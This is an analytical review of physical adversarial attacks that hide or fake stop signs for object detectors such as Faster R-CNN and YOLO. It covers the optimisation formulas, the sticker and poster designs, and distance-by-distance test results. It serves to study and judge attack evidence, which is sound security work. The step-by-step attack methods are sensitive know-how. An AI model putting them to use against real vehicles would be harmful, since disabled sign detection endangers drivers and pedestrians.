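Earlier research had shown that simple image processing could remove many adversarial perturbations. Lu and colleagues tested two methods fast enough to run on every frame. One shrinks the image to half its resolution and then enlarges it again. The other, total variation denoising, smooths away fine detail while keeping strong edges.

Both methods defeated the faint perturbations made for single images. Faster R-CNN had missed all ten of those signs and afterwards found all ten. The methods did little against the large patterns. With the three patterns added digitally, the detector found the sign in 12 of 260 frames before either method was applied, 27 after the change of resolution and 19 after the smoothing. For the printed signs, the counts were 285, 274 and 289 of 595 frames, respectively.

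Lu and colleagues hypothesized that tiny perturbations work by numerical accumulation, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, and that image processing easily disrupts this accumulation. They suggested that obvious perturbations work by pattern recognition. The detector would respond to them much as it responds to the visible features of ordinary objects, and that response would persist through small changes.

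The first half of the hypothesis fits the results well, but the second half claims more than is needed to explain them. Halving an image's resolution removes about as much detail as doubling the distance to the sign, and the training frames already showed the sign at many distances. A pattern fitted to those frames had to rely on coarse features, which remain after blurring whether or not they resemble anything.

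One hint that the resemblance matters is that Faster R-CNN reported a kite in place of the stop sign in some of the digitally altered frames, which suggests that the pattern had features in common with kites. But Chen and colleagues noticed that their version of Faster R-CNN could detect some classes at small sizes, including kites, but not a very small truck. The sign's size may therefore explain the label as much as its pattern does.

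### Two stickers that hid a sign from YOLO

Stickers would be easier to put up than a poster covering a whole stop sign, so Lu and colleagues tried confining the changes to a fixed region of the sign. The attack mostly failed, even with a very large number of updates and extremely strong colours. It sometimes hid distant signs in digital frames but never those at medium or close range. Attacks on faces with the same restriction failed entirely.

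The December note by Eykholt and colleagues reports the opposite result. They computed a pattern confined to two rectangles, one above and one below the word "STOP", then printed the rectangles and attached them to a real sign. They ran the second version of YOLO on several photographs and a short video at its default setting, which reports any object detected with at least 25% confidence. In the video, YOLO found the sign only when the camera was close. They argued that a car that first detects a stop sign from a few feet away probably cannot brake in time.

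They also ran Faster R-CNN on the video, although they had not used that detector to compute the stickers, and reported that it missed the sign in many frames.

The two results are compatible. Lu and colleagues' method had not found a working sticker for Faster R-CNN, but that does not prove that none exists. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a different detector with a different algorithm. They also required the pattern to work wherever the sign stood in the scene, because they expected it to fail otherwise as soon as the sign moved in the frame. Lu and colleagues relied on the variation in position that their training videos happened to contain.

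The note was nevertheless weak evidence at the time. It doesn't report how many frames YOLO missed the sign in, or how often YOLO detected the same sign without stickers. It only outlines the algorithm and leaves the details to a later paper, so nobody could repeat the experiment. Chen and colleagues made the same complaint and added that the video showed an indoor test over a short distance. A stop sign is large in the frame at that distance, which makes the misses more impressive, but the test did not show whether YOLO would also miss the sign at the distance where a car has to start braking.

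Both groups found that the detector recovered once the camera was close. The Illinois group saw this pattern in its frame counts, while the sticker group observed it in one video.

### Were these the first attacks on detectors?

The December paper claims "the first adversarial examples that can fool detectors", which is wrong as worded. It also repeats, almost word for word, an October statement that all the attacks its authors knew of were attacks on classifiers.

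Xie and colleagues had attacked Faster R-CNN in March 2017, four months before the dispute began. They gave a wrong label to every proposed box that overlapped an object, then changed the image step by step until the detector assigned those labels. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, four versions of the detector scored between 59% and 72% before the attack and between 2% and 6% after it. The changes were too faint to see. In the paper's sample image, no colour value changed by as much as 10 steps out of 255.

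Xie and colleagues had also run into a version of the problem that the Illinois group later called box shift. Altering the image changes which boxes the first stage of the detector proposes, so an attack on the original boxes can fail on the new ones. Xie and colleagues attacked about 3,000 boxes per image instead of 300, which left most possible boxes within a few pixels of one they had attacked, and the errors spread to the new boxes. This was already evidence that an attacker could get around box shift in digital images.

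An attack on a detector had also worked through a camera before December 2017. McCoyd and Wagner (2016), in *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, made images in which people noticed no face but the Viola-Jones face detector found one. They displayed the images on a tablet and photographed them with a webcam. Their initial images failed this test, so they modelled the blur, noise and uneven brightness that the screen and camera added, and searched for images that would still work despite them. The detector then found a face in one such image 97% of the time.

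That experiment was much easier than hiding a stop sign from a car. The tablet and the webcam stayed in fixed positions inside a box, so there was only one view. Viola-Jones also uses a sequence of simple comparisons between the brightness of rectangles, rather than a neural network. The images created a false detection, whereas hiding a stop sign means suppressing a true one.

The Illinois group's achievement was narrower. Lu, Sibai and Fabry computed one pattern for many views, confined it to the sign, printed it and recorded a neural network detector missing the sign from a moving car. None of the earlier attacks had done that. Xie and colleagues had computed a separate perturbation for each image, spread it over the whole picture and printed nothing. The sticker note of the same month gave no counts to compare with the Illinois group's. The Illinois signs did not make the detector report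 a wrong object chosen in advance. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, credits Chen and colleagues with the first attack of that kind on stop sign detection.

Researchers considered the matter unsettled even after the December results. Chen and colleagues wrote in April 2018 that attempts to attack detectors physically "remain unsatisfactory". Eykholt and colleagues, who had made one of those attempts, still called detectors' vulnerability to physical attacks an open question that July.

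## 2018: printed signs tested on the approach to a detector

Two papers from 2018 gave the full method and frame counts missing from the sticker note of December 2017. In April, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues published *ShapeShifter*, which described an attack on Faster R-CNN that they tested by driving towards printed stop signs from about 200 feet (61 m). In July, Eykholt and colleagues published the details of their attack on YOLO, which they filmed from 30 feet (9 m).

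### Attacking every proposed region at once

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues named box shift, the varying offset between a detector's boxes and the sign, as one of the main obstacles to an attack. They knew of no research on how the boxes are distributed around an object, which made the effect look hard to model.

Chen and colleagues didn't need a model of it, because the detector itself supplies the boxes. They started from EOT, the July 2017 method of averaging an attack over random views, and extended the average to every box that the detector proposes in each view:

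$$\arg\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(x, \tanh x'),\, y'\big)\right] + c\,\|\tanh x' - x_o\|_2^2$$

Here $M_t$ shifts, rotates or rescales the altered sign and pastes it onto a background photograph $x$. The detector proposes $m$ boxes in that scene, and $L_i$ is the loss for the attacker's label $y'$ in box $i$. The function $\tanh$ keeps colour values in their valid range. The last term penalises departures from a normal sign $x_o$, and a smaller $c$ allows a more conspicuous pattern.

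Each update has four steps:

1. Paste the current pattern into a scene under a random transformation.
2. Run the detector's first stage and record the boxes that remain after it has removed near-duplicates.
3. Hold those boxes fixed and compute the average loss for the attacker's label over all of them.
4. Adjust the pattern to lower that average, then return to step 1, where the detector proposes new boxes.

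The boxes have to stay fixed in step 3 because the removal of near-duplicates either keeps a box or discards it. A tiny change in the pattern usually doesn't change that choice and occasionally reverses it, so there is no useful gradient. Fixing the boxes ignores the pattern's effect on the proposals within one update, but the next update starts with new proposals. Chen and colleagues found that this worked well enough in practice.

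Box shift thus becomes one more variation to average over, like zoom or rotation, and the detector's own imprecise boxes supply the sample of offsets. A single confident box is enough to reveal the sign, but averaging the loss still concentrates the attack on such a box. If ten boxes cover the sign, and nine give the attacker's label a probability of 99% while the tenth gives it 1%, the tenth accounts for 98% of the total under the usual logarithmic loss. The next update therefore mostly targets that box.

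The attack worked on the road, so box shift does not protect this detector. It is less clear how much box shift hinders the attacker, because Chen and colleagues did not compute a comparison pattern without the varied boxes.

### Strong and faint patterns indoors

A pattern robust enough to print needed such a small $c$, and so such a weak penalty on distance from a normal sign, that people had difficulty recognising the result as a stop sign. Chen and colleagues therefore changed only the red area and left the white lettering intact. They made one pattern to be detected as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything other than a stop sign, each in a strong and a faint version.

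They photographed the printed signs indoors from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60°. The table shows how often the detector's most confident result was not "stop sign", counting photographs in which it detected nothing.

| Pattern | Strong version | Faint version |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Sports ball | 14 of 15 (93%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
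| Any wrong label | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Chen and colleagues left the faint patterns out of their road results because the patterns were too weak. This agrees with Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who found in December 2017 that a pattern has to be conspicuous to keep working when the view changes.

All three strong patterns failed at 60°, where the detector recognised the stop sign with at least 70% confidence. Chen and colleagues blamed the distortion of a slanted view, which they had not simulated. The failure matters little for a car. If the sign stands 3 m to the side, the camera reaches an angle of 60° only 1.7 m before the sign, and the sign leaves the view of a forward camera with a 66° field of view at 33°.

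The failure is more informative about the method, which is not guaranteed to work from views that the attacker leaves out. *Talk Proposal* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a T-shirt pattern made by the same attack was placed on a pedestrian in the driving simulator CARLA. The pattern worked only from a limited set of camera positions and angles.

### Three drives from 200 feet

For the road test, Chen and colleagues stood each printed sign beside a real one in a car park. They drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 miles an hour, filming with a phone on the windscreen, and ran Faster R-CNN on every frame. They counted any detection with at least 30% confidence. The software's default is 50%, so this lower threshold made the test harder for the attacker.

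| Pattern | Frames | Stop sign | Other object | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 (person) | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 (sports ball) | 284 |
| Any wrong label | 367 | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

The detector found the real sign in every frame of all three videos. This is a much better control than the one in December, when the clean signs were smaller than the altered ones and the detector often missed them. Both signs now shared the same light, distance and camera, so none of those can explain why the detector missed only one.

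The wrong labels help rule out another explanation, that the detector would miss any badly defaced sign. Random damage is unlikely to make a detector report a person in 190 frames of one video and a sports ball in 161 of another. The detector also recognised four real signs in the COCO collection that had foreign lettering, stickers, graffiti or weather damage, three of them with 99% confidence. But those photographs were hand-picked, and a print with the same colours in scrambled order would have been a closer comparison.

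The sports ball result is easier to explain than the person result. Chen and colleagues observed that the sports ball pattern looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball in one corner of the sign, and the detector drew its box around that part. They saw nothing like a person in the other pattern. In both cases, it is more surprising that the octagon and the word "STOP" no longer produced a detection.

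The recordings also cover the distances at which a driver has to brake. At 24 frames a second, 405 frames last about 17 seconds, so the car averaged 8 miles an hour and the camera captured one frame every 15 cm. If the car kept a steady speed, more than half of the frames came from beyond 27.7 m, the distance Han and colleagues' car needed for an emergency stop.

The perfect score for the real sign is surprising at that range. A 4K camera with the field of view assumed earlier would record a 30-inch sign 200 feet away as about 37 pixels wide, and the resizing in the original Faster R-CNN would shrink it to about 10. In December, the Illinois group's version of this detector had missed most of the distant clean signs against the sky. Chen and colleagues gave no counts by distance that would explain the difference.

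Each pattern also had only one reported drive, so the 367 frames for the third pattern amount to far fewer than 367 independent tests. That pattern had been less effective at fooling the detector indoors. There, from 25 feet straight ahead, the detector recognised the sign as a stop sign with 91% confidence, but it never did so on the drive, which passed through the same distance. Differences in the light, the background or the camera evidently had a large effect. A slow, straight approach in a car park covers few of the road conditions that could have a similar effect.

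### Seven other detectors

Chen and colleagues next ran other detectors on the indoor photographs of the strong patterns. They wrote that they had tried eight, but the first in their list is the attacked model, so only seven were other detectors. The table shows in how many of the 15 photographs each detector found a stop sign, even if it gave another object a higher score. By this stricter count, the attacked model found the sign in 3, 1 and 5 photographs.

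| Detector | Person | Sports ball | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| SSD, MobileNet-V2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-V2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

SSD and R-FCN are two other detector designs. The second name in each row is the backbone, the network that extracts features from the image. Four of the seven detectors found the sign in most photographs, whatever the pattern. The other three usually missed the sign with the person pattern. Ordinary errors can hardly explain those misses, because the same three detectors found the sign with the third pattern in at least 12 of the 15 positions.

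Chen and colleagues suggested that the patterns transferred poorly because the team had computed them in many small steps, which tends to fit a perturbation closely to one model. That may explain the weak transfer, but not why the person pattern transferred so much better than the other two, since the same procedure produced all three. The person pattern did so despite a heavier penalty for departing from a normal sign. Perhaps making a detector label a sign as a person relies on features that more networks share, but three patterns are too few to tell.

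A shared backbone does not explain the results either. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found that similar backbones were the main reason faint digital perturbations carried over between models. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy score of another model with that backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, but reduced the score of a Faster R-CNN with a different backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. In the 2018 test, SSD with Inception-V2 had the same type of backbone as the attacked detector, yet it detected the sign in at least 11 of 15 photographs.

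These patterns transferred poorly to other detectors, but other patterns can do better. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average success rate of 95% when a newer stop-sign attack was transferred to two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. In 2018, however, an attacker who didn't know which detector a car used had little reason to expect a given print to work.

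### Lowering the highest score in YOLO's grid

The first patterns that Eykholt and colleagues made for YOLO failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image. The researchers had to account for the sign's position relative to YOLO's grid rather than for box shift.

They began with RP2, their earlier method for fooling classifiers, and replaced its loss with the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the output:

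$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P(s, b, y, f_\theta(x))$$

Here $s$ runs over the 361 grid cells, $b$ over the five boxes in each cell, and $P$ is the probability that the detector $f_\theta$ assigns to the label $y$, "stop sign", in scene $x$. The sign disappears from the output once the highest of these probabilities falls below the detection threshold. Each update targets only one box, as in the Illinois group's December attack, which also used the maximum score.

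The optimisation also placed the sign at a random position in the scene and rotated it by a random angle each time. Eykholt and colleagues list changes of perspective, size and position in their introduction, but they mention only position and rotation when they describe the method. This matters because the Illinois argument of July 2017 was mainly about size. If the optimisation did not vary the size, the pattern worked over a range of distances largely because its design was smooth.

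RP2 had limited the overall strength of the perturbation, which produced speckled patterns that lost their effect with distance. Eykholt and colleagues replaced that limit with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four black (0) and four white (1) pixels, the total variation is 7 if the colours alternate but 1 if all the black pixels come first, although the strength of the pattern is the same. The penalty therefore favours broad patches, which a camera can resolve from farther away. Eykholt and colleagues reported that it increased the attack's range.

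They tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster covering the whole sign, and ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the videos. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Test | YOLO, poster | YOLO, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

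Eykholt and colleagues had computed the patterns on YOLO, so the figures for Faster R-CNN measure transfer. They look better than most of the transfer results for ShapeShifter, but the two tests used different thresholds. By default, the version of Faster R-CNN that Eykholt and colleagues ran reports only detections with at least 80% confidence. A stop sign with a score of 75% would therefore count as a miss in their test and as a detection in the ShapeShifter test.

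Even with that advantage, the stickers hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in fewer than one in five outdoor frames. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had mostly failed to make stickers that fooled the same type of detector. By mid-2018, the attack that worked reliably on Faster R-CNN outdoors had to alter nearly the whole face of the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that caused YOLO to detect stop signs where there were none. When they put several copies on a cupboard or an office wall, YOLO detected a stop sign in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Because of limited resources, they had simulated fewer changes of view for this attack, and they thought this was probably why the results varied so much.

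### How the outdoor video was filmed

For their outdoor test, Eykholt and colleagues recorded "several seconds of video", starting 30 feet from the sign and ending when it had left the picture. They did not describe the test as a drive, and they listed moving vehicles among the settings they had yet to test. In the lecture slides *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Evtimov describes a drive-by test from about 250 feet for the group's earlier attack on classifiers, but none for the attack on detectors.

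The frame counts suggest that someone carried the camera on foot. The outdoor videos run through YOLO contain 215 and 230 frames. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for phones, each would last between seven and eight seconds. Covering 30 feet in that time means moving at a little under 3 miles an hour.

In December 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues had made a stronger claim in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*. They wrote that a self-driving car would not see such a sign, because the detectors in their video found it only from about 3 to 4 feet away. A camera approaching steadily from 30 feet would record about 12% of its frames within that distance, close to the 15% in which YOLO found the stickered sign indoors. Outdoors, YOLO found the sign in 36.5% of frames, which does not fit the 2017 description.

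The short range is a more serious limitation than the slow pace. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour has to start braking well before it is 30 feet (9 m) from the sign. If the detector recognises the sign at 30 m, a later miss at 9 m makes little difference. The test also had no unaltered sign for comparison.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) later supplied much of the missing evidence in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They rebuilt the attack because they could not obtain the original code. In the same outdoor set-up, their version hid the sign from YOLO in 61.0% of frames, close to the original 63.5%. They then filmed the sign from a more realistic path, along a road with the sign beside it. The table shows how often YOLO detected the clean and altered signs, with each rate based on at least 400 frames.

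| Distance | Clean sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |

The clean sign's perfect score at close range suggests that the pattern caused the misses in the original test. Beyond 10 m, though, YOLO found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one, so the attack had no visible effect at the distances that matter most for braking.

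The attack was also much weaker between 5 and 10 m than expected from the result of the straight approach. Distance alone cannot explain the difference, because even if YOLO had missed the sign in every frame closer than 4 m, these rates would give at most 53% over a steady approach from 30 feet, below the 61.0% that Wang and colleagues measured. The direction of view, the light or some other condition must have helped the attack in the first test.

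Eykholt and colleagues had already recognised that from far away, at sharp angles or in poor light, their camera recorded only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and lost the pattern's details. The Illinois group had relied on the same loss of detail in July 2017. Eykholt and colleagues suggested that an attacker might have to change the sign's outline, for example by attaching something to its edges.

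### The July question a year later

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues had asked whether anyone could build a pattern that keeps fooling a model from most distances and angles. The 2018 tests showed that this was possible for a known detector and a conspicuous pattern. ShapeShifter provides the best evidence because its drives began far beyond braking distance and included a real sign in every frame. Faster R-CNN recognised the altered signs in only one of 1,217 frames. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues had expected a pattern to fool a detector only occasionally, if at all.

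The result also bears on a theoretical puzzle in their October paper about how a network could make consistent errors across a whole range of views. They had considered whether training on many views of an object might make a network treat those views alike, even when it mislabels them. They wanted "fairly compelling evidence" before believing this, and preferred the explanation that close cropping had removed the variation. Cropping cannot explain the results of the ShapeShifter drives, because the detector had to locate the sign.

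Some researchers doubted that such conspicuous attacks mattered. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the stickers of July 2017 took far more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. A self-driving car must cope with stop signs that have blown over or were never put up, regardless of attacks. The same argument applies to the patterns for detectors, and it is a strong reason not to treat them as the most likely form of sabotage. However, a bag also hides the sign from human drivers, who would probably report it. Chen and colleagues kept the lettering legible so that people would still recognise their signs as stop signs.

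Having to know the detector was a tighter restriction on the attacks. Both used the full details of publicly available models trained on COCO. Chen and colleagues doubted that a safety-critical system would use such a model, because COCO's categories include objects, such as sports balls, that few of these systems need to detect. A carmaker's own detector would have different training images and labels, and probably a different backbone. Most of the seven other detectors that Chen and colleagues tested had found the signs despite the patterns.

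## Since 2019: patterns designed for the whole range of distances and angles

The 2018 attacks on detectors used one texture for the whole approach and relied on random changes of view to make it robust. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a security conference in 2019, instead used separate parts of the pattern for near and far views in its appearing attack, which makes the detector report a stop sign where there is only a 60 cm square poster. The paper's hiding attack, which puts stickers on a real stop sign to make the detector miss it, did not divide the pattern this way.

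### Two patterns in one poster

The third version of YOLO searches each frame with three grids, for large, medium and small objects, and reports an object if any one of them finds it. Zhao and colleagues aimed at the finest grid, with 52 × 52 cells, because it judges small objects from few pixels and is therefore the easiest to deceive. From far away, the whole poster is small enough for this grid. Close up the poster is too large, but its centre is about the right size. Each update therefore depends on how large the poster appears:

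$$X_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\begin{cases} X_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J(X_i)) & \text{if } S_p \le S_{thres} \\ X_i + \epsilon\,M_{center}\,\mathrm{sign}(J(X_i)) & \text{if } S_p > S_{thres} \end{cases}$$

Here $J(X_i)$ is the gradient for the current poster $X_i$, $S_p$ is the poster's size in the image, and the mask $M_{center}$ blocks changes outside the centre. The update changes the whole poster when it appears small in the image, and only the centre when it appears large. If the centre were a third as wide as the poster, it would look as large from 8 m as the whole poster does from 24 m.

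With this design, Zhao and colleagues accepted an important part of Lu and colleagues' July 2017 argument, that a perturbation is most effective at some particular distance and weaker at others. They worked around that limit by printing two textures with different best distances. They measured the benefit of their other techniques but not of this one, so it is unclear how much worse a single texture would have been.

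The trick is harder to use for hiding a sign. A poster has to trigger a detection in only one of the three grids, so the attacker can pick the weakest, but a sign stays hidden only if none of the three detects it.

On a cloudy day, the poster succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 m at every angle tested, up to 60°, and in over 80% of frames from straight ahead, out to 25 m. On a sunny day, its success rate fell quickly beyond 15 m, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to reflections.

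### Stickers tested from 5 to 25 metres

For the hiding attack, Zhao and colleagues covered 20–25% of the stop sign with stickers. They optimised the pattern on street photographs found with a search engine, placing the sign where a real one would stand. They made the pattern disturb the network's internal features as well as its final scores. In tests filmed straight ahead from 5 to 25 m, the realistic backgrounds raised the average success rate on YOLOv3 from 31% to 53%, and disturbing the internal features raised it to 60%.

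The stickers worked better from far away. Averaged over four angles, they hid the sign in 89% of frames at 20–25 m and 70% at 10–15 m. At the longer distance, YOLOv3 found signs without stickers in 72% to 93% of frames, depending on the angle, so ordinary misses explain only a small part of the 89%.

The stickers also worked better at a wide angle, succeeding in 83% of frames at 60° compared with 60% straight ahead. ShapeShifter's patterns had failed at 60°. The improvement matters little on a straight road, because the sign leaves a forward camera's view well before the angle reaches 60°.

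The road tests started 25 m from the sign or poster, with a passenger filming it. The table shows the share of frames in which the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded.

| Attack | Straight road, 6 km/h | Straight road, 30 km/h | Crossroad, 6 km/h | Crossroad, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 75% | 72% | 64% | 60% |
| Appearing | 63% | 76% | 81% | 78% |

Speed made little difference to the hiding attack. But a passenger who keeps a phone pointed at the sign keeps the sign near the centre of the image, which a fixed camera would not do.

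The paper's headline success rate of up to 92.4% comes from an indoor recording with the camera facing the sign. Outdoors, the rate was 53% for a sign on a pole and 76.6% without the pole. Tests that pasted signs into 10,000 images also had higher success rates indoors and without a pole. With a pole, the rates were 89% indoors and 73% outdoors, and without one they were 97% indoors and 87% outdoors.

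In October 2017, Lu and colleagues had argued that a sign's surroundings help a detector recognise it, but neither side had isolated the effect. These comparisons nearly isolate it and support the argument. They also show that an indoor test can considerably exaggerate an attack's effectiveness.

### Simulating a moving car's camera

In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues extended EOT, which averages an attack over random views, by adding blur to imitate a shaking camera and changes of resolution to imitate distance. They also placed the sign at a random position in a street scene for each update. They attacked a YOLOv5 detector trained on Chinese road signs and mostly targeted a 40 km/h speed limit sign.

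For a 640-pixel image, YOLOv5 predicts 25,200 boxes, most of which have nothing to do with the sign. For the hiding attack, Jia and colleagues kept only boxes that overlapped the sign by more than half and lowered the confidence of the top ten. If $P$ is the probability that a box contains an object, the loss for that box is $1/(1-P)$. The loss is 2 when $P$ is 50% and 100 when $P$ is 99%, so the boxes most likely to reveal the sign dominate each update.

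They recorded more than 100,000 frames at distances up to 30 m and angles up to 60°, in sun, under cloud and at night. The hiding attack worked best in sunshine. Under cloud, its success rate fell to 50% at 25–30 m straight ahead, and at night it fell below 70% at 10–15 m.

The attack meant to turn "40" into "60" was more sensitive to distance. With the sign 1.5 m above the ground on a sunny day, it succeeded in 54% of frames at 20–25 m and only 3% at 25–30 m. With the same pattern mounted at 5.5 m, those rates rose to 96% and 57%, but the success rate within 10 m fell by 45 percentage points.

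Jia and colleagues then drove towards the signs at 20–30 km/h, starting 30 m away. The hiding attack succeeded in 96% of 824 frames and the "60" attack in 93% of 645.

The second figure is hard to reconcile with the results by distance for the lower sign. Even if the attack never failed within 20 m, those rates would give at most 76% over a steady approach. The light or the sign's height may have differed. The score also counts only frames in which the detector would read the sign correctly without the attack, so distant frames may have contributed little.

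The hiding pattern also worked on four other detectors trained on the same signs, with success rates of 71% to 98%. The "60" pattern reached 59% on Faster R-CNN but 0% on CenterNet, a detector with a quite different design. Jia and colleagues also tried the hiding attack and an untargeted one on a production car.

### The same attacks filmed from the roadside

Wang and colleagues, whose 2023 retest of the 2018 stickers found no effect beyond 10 m, also tested these two attacks on stop signs. They printed the sign images that Zhao and colleagues had used and rebuilt the 2022 attack. The table shows how often each detector found the roadside sign when they filmed along the road.

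| Distance | YOLOv3, clean sign | YOLOv3, 2019 pattern | YOLOv5, clean sign | YOLOv5, 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 93.7% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 80.1% | 38.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 11.8% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 6.7% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
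| 35–40 m | 1.0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the nine distance bands, the 2022 attack hid the sign from YOLOv5 in 41% of frames, but by the same averaging YOLOv5 would have missed the clean sign in 26%. Nearly all of the attack's effect was between 20 and 40 m, and it did almost nothing between 5 and 20 m.

The 2019 pattern also did much worse than in the original tests. Zhao and colleagues had reported 60% success straight ahead between 5 and 25 m, but these rates give about 18% over the same distances. The roadside view, the camera, the printing and a different copy of YOLOv3 could each have contributed, and the test does not separate their effects.

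Wang and colleagues traced part of the weakness to the sizes that attackers used in EOT. Earlier attacks chose the sign's width in pixels uniformly from a range. A car at constant speed spends equal time on each metre of road, and far away a metre hardly changes the sign's size. The camera therefore records many frames of a small sign and few of a large one, and the probability of a width $s$ is

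$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

With the camera assumed earlier, a 30-inch sign grows from 25 to 152 pixels as the car approaches from 30 m to 5 m. At constant speed, the car records 80% of its frames from beyond 10 m, but sampling image sizes uniformly would give those distances only 40% of the training views.

Optimising an attack for a wider range of sizes does not necessarily make it more effective. In simulation, Wang and colleagues optimised the 2018 attack on YOLOv2 for two size ranges and measured how often each version hid the sign.

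| Widths used in the optimisation | 4–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–100 pixels | 6.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% | 81.1% | 100% |
| 30–416 pixels | 98.6% | 6.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 58.5% |

Optimising for the wider range produced a pattern that worked at very short distances and far away, but almost never in between. This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that it is hard to make a single texture work at every distance, although it comes from one attack on an old detector, and better optimisation might give a better result.

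Wang and colleagues' own solution left out the closest distances. They sampled sizes by the formula above, but only for distances between the point where the car must brake and the point where the detector can first find a clean sign. On YOLOv5 outdoors, this raised the rebuilt 2022 attack's success rate from 11.8% to 93.4% at 20–25 m and from 0.3% to 47.2% at 15–20 m, but the rate stayed at zero at 5–10 m.

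Adding a penalty for fine detail made the pattern effective over more distances but weakened it where it had worked best. Success rose to 51.7% at 5–10 m and fell to 23.8% at 20–25 m.

### Patches on 14,651 photographed signs

Tests with printed patterns involve a handful of signs, usually on one road. For *REAP*, published in 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues instead collected street photographs containing 14,651 real signs and simulated how a patch would look on each one. Their method uses four reference points on a sign to tilt and scale the patch, and the sign's brightness and contrast to relight it. They checked the method on 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a sign with and without a printed patch.

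The attacker had full access to the detector and computed one patch for each type of sign from five photographs. The table shows how often three detectors missed or mislabelled a sign.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

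Hingun and colleagues measured the effect of realism by comparing a simplified version of the benchmark, with 11 groups of signs, with the usual digital test, which pastes a drawn sign onto random backgrounds. On Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch's success rate fell from 73% in the digital test to 39% on the benchmark. It fell from 89% to 39% on YOLOF and from 57% to 28% on DINO. For the largest patches, it fell only from 96–100% to 82–86%. Realistic conditions greatly weakened small patches, but patches about as large as those in the 2018 and 2019 sticker attacks remained effective.

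Lighting affected attack success more than tilt did. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting, attack success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the geometry had less effect. Lighting had seemed a minor obstacle in Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 test, where changes in brightness and contrast stopped few adversarial images from working. We can learn little about distance from Hingun and colleagues' comparison, because even the simplest geometry scaled the patch to fit the sign.

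The benchmark may understate what a determined attacker could do. A patch that has to work on every sign of one type is harder to make than a patch for one particular junction. The rates also pool near and far signs, so they do not measure whether a patch works for long enough as a car approaches a sign.

Training the detectors on patched signs helped some of them greatly. DINO then missed only 3.6% of signs with the largest patches, though YOLOF still missed 57.7%. Hingun and colleagues were surprised by the robustness and called for further research before anyone relies on it.

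### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The widest range on current detectors comes from an appearing attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which uses posters made with an image generator. The generator draws features such as a ghost in place of the word "STOP". The researchers computed the poster on YOLOv5 and filmed it from straight ahead on a sunny day. The table shows how often five of the seven detectors they tested reported a stop sign.

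| Distance | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 93% | 80% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
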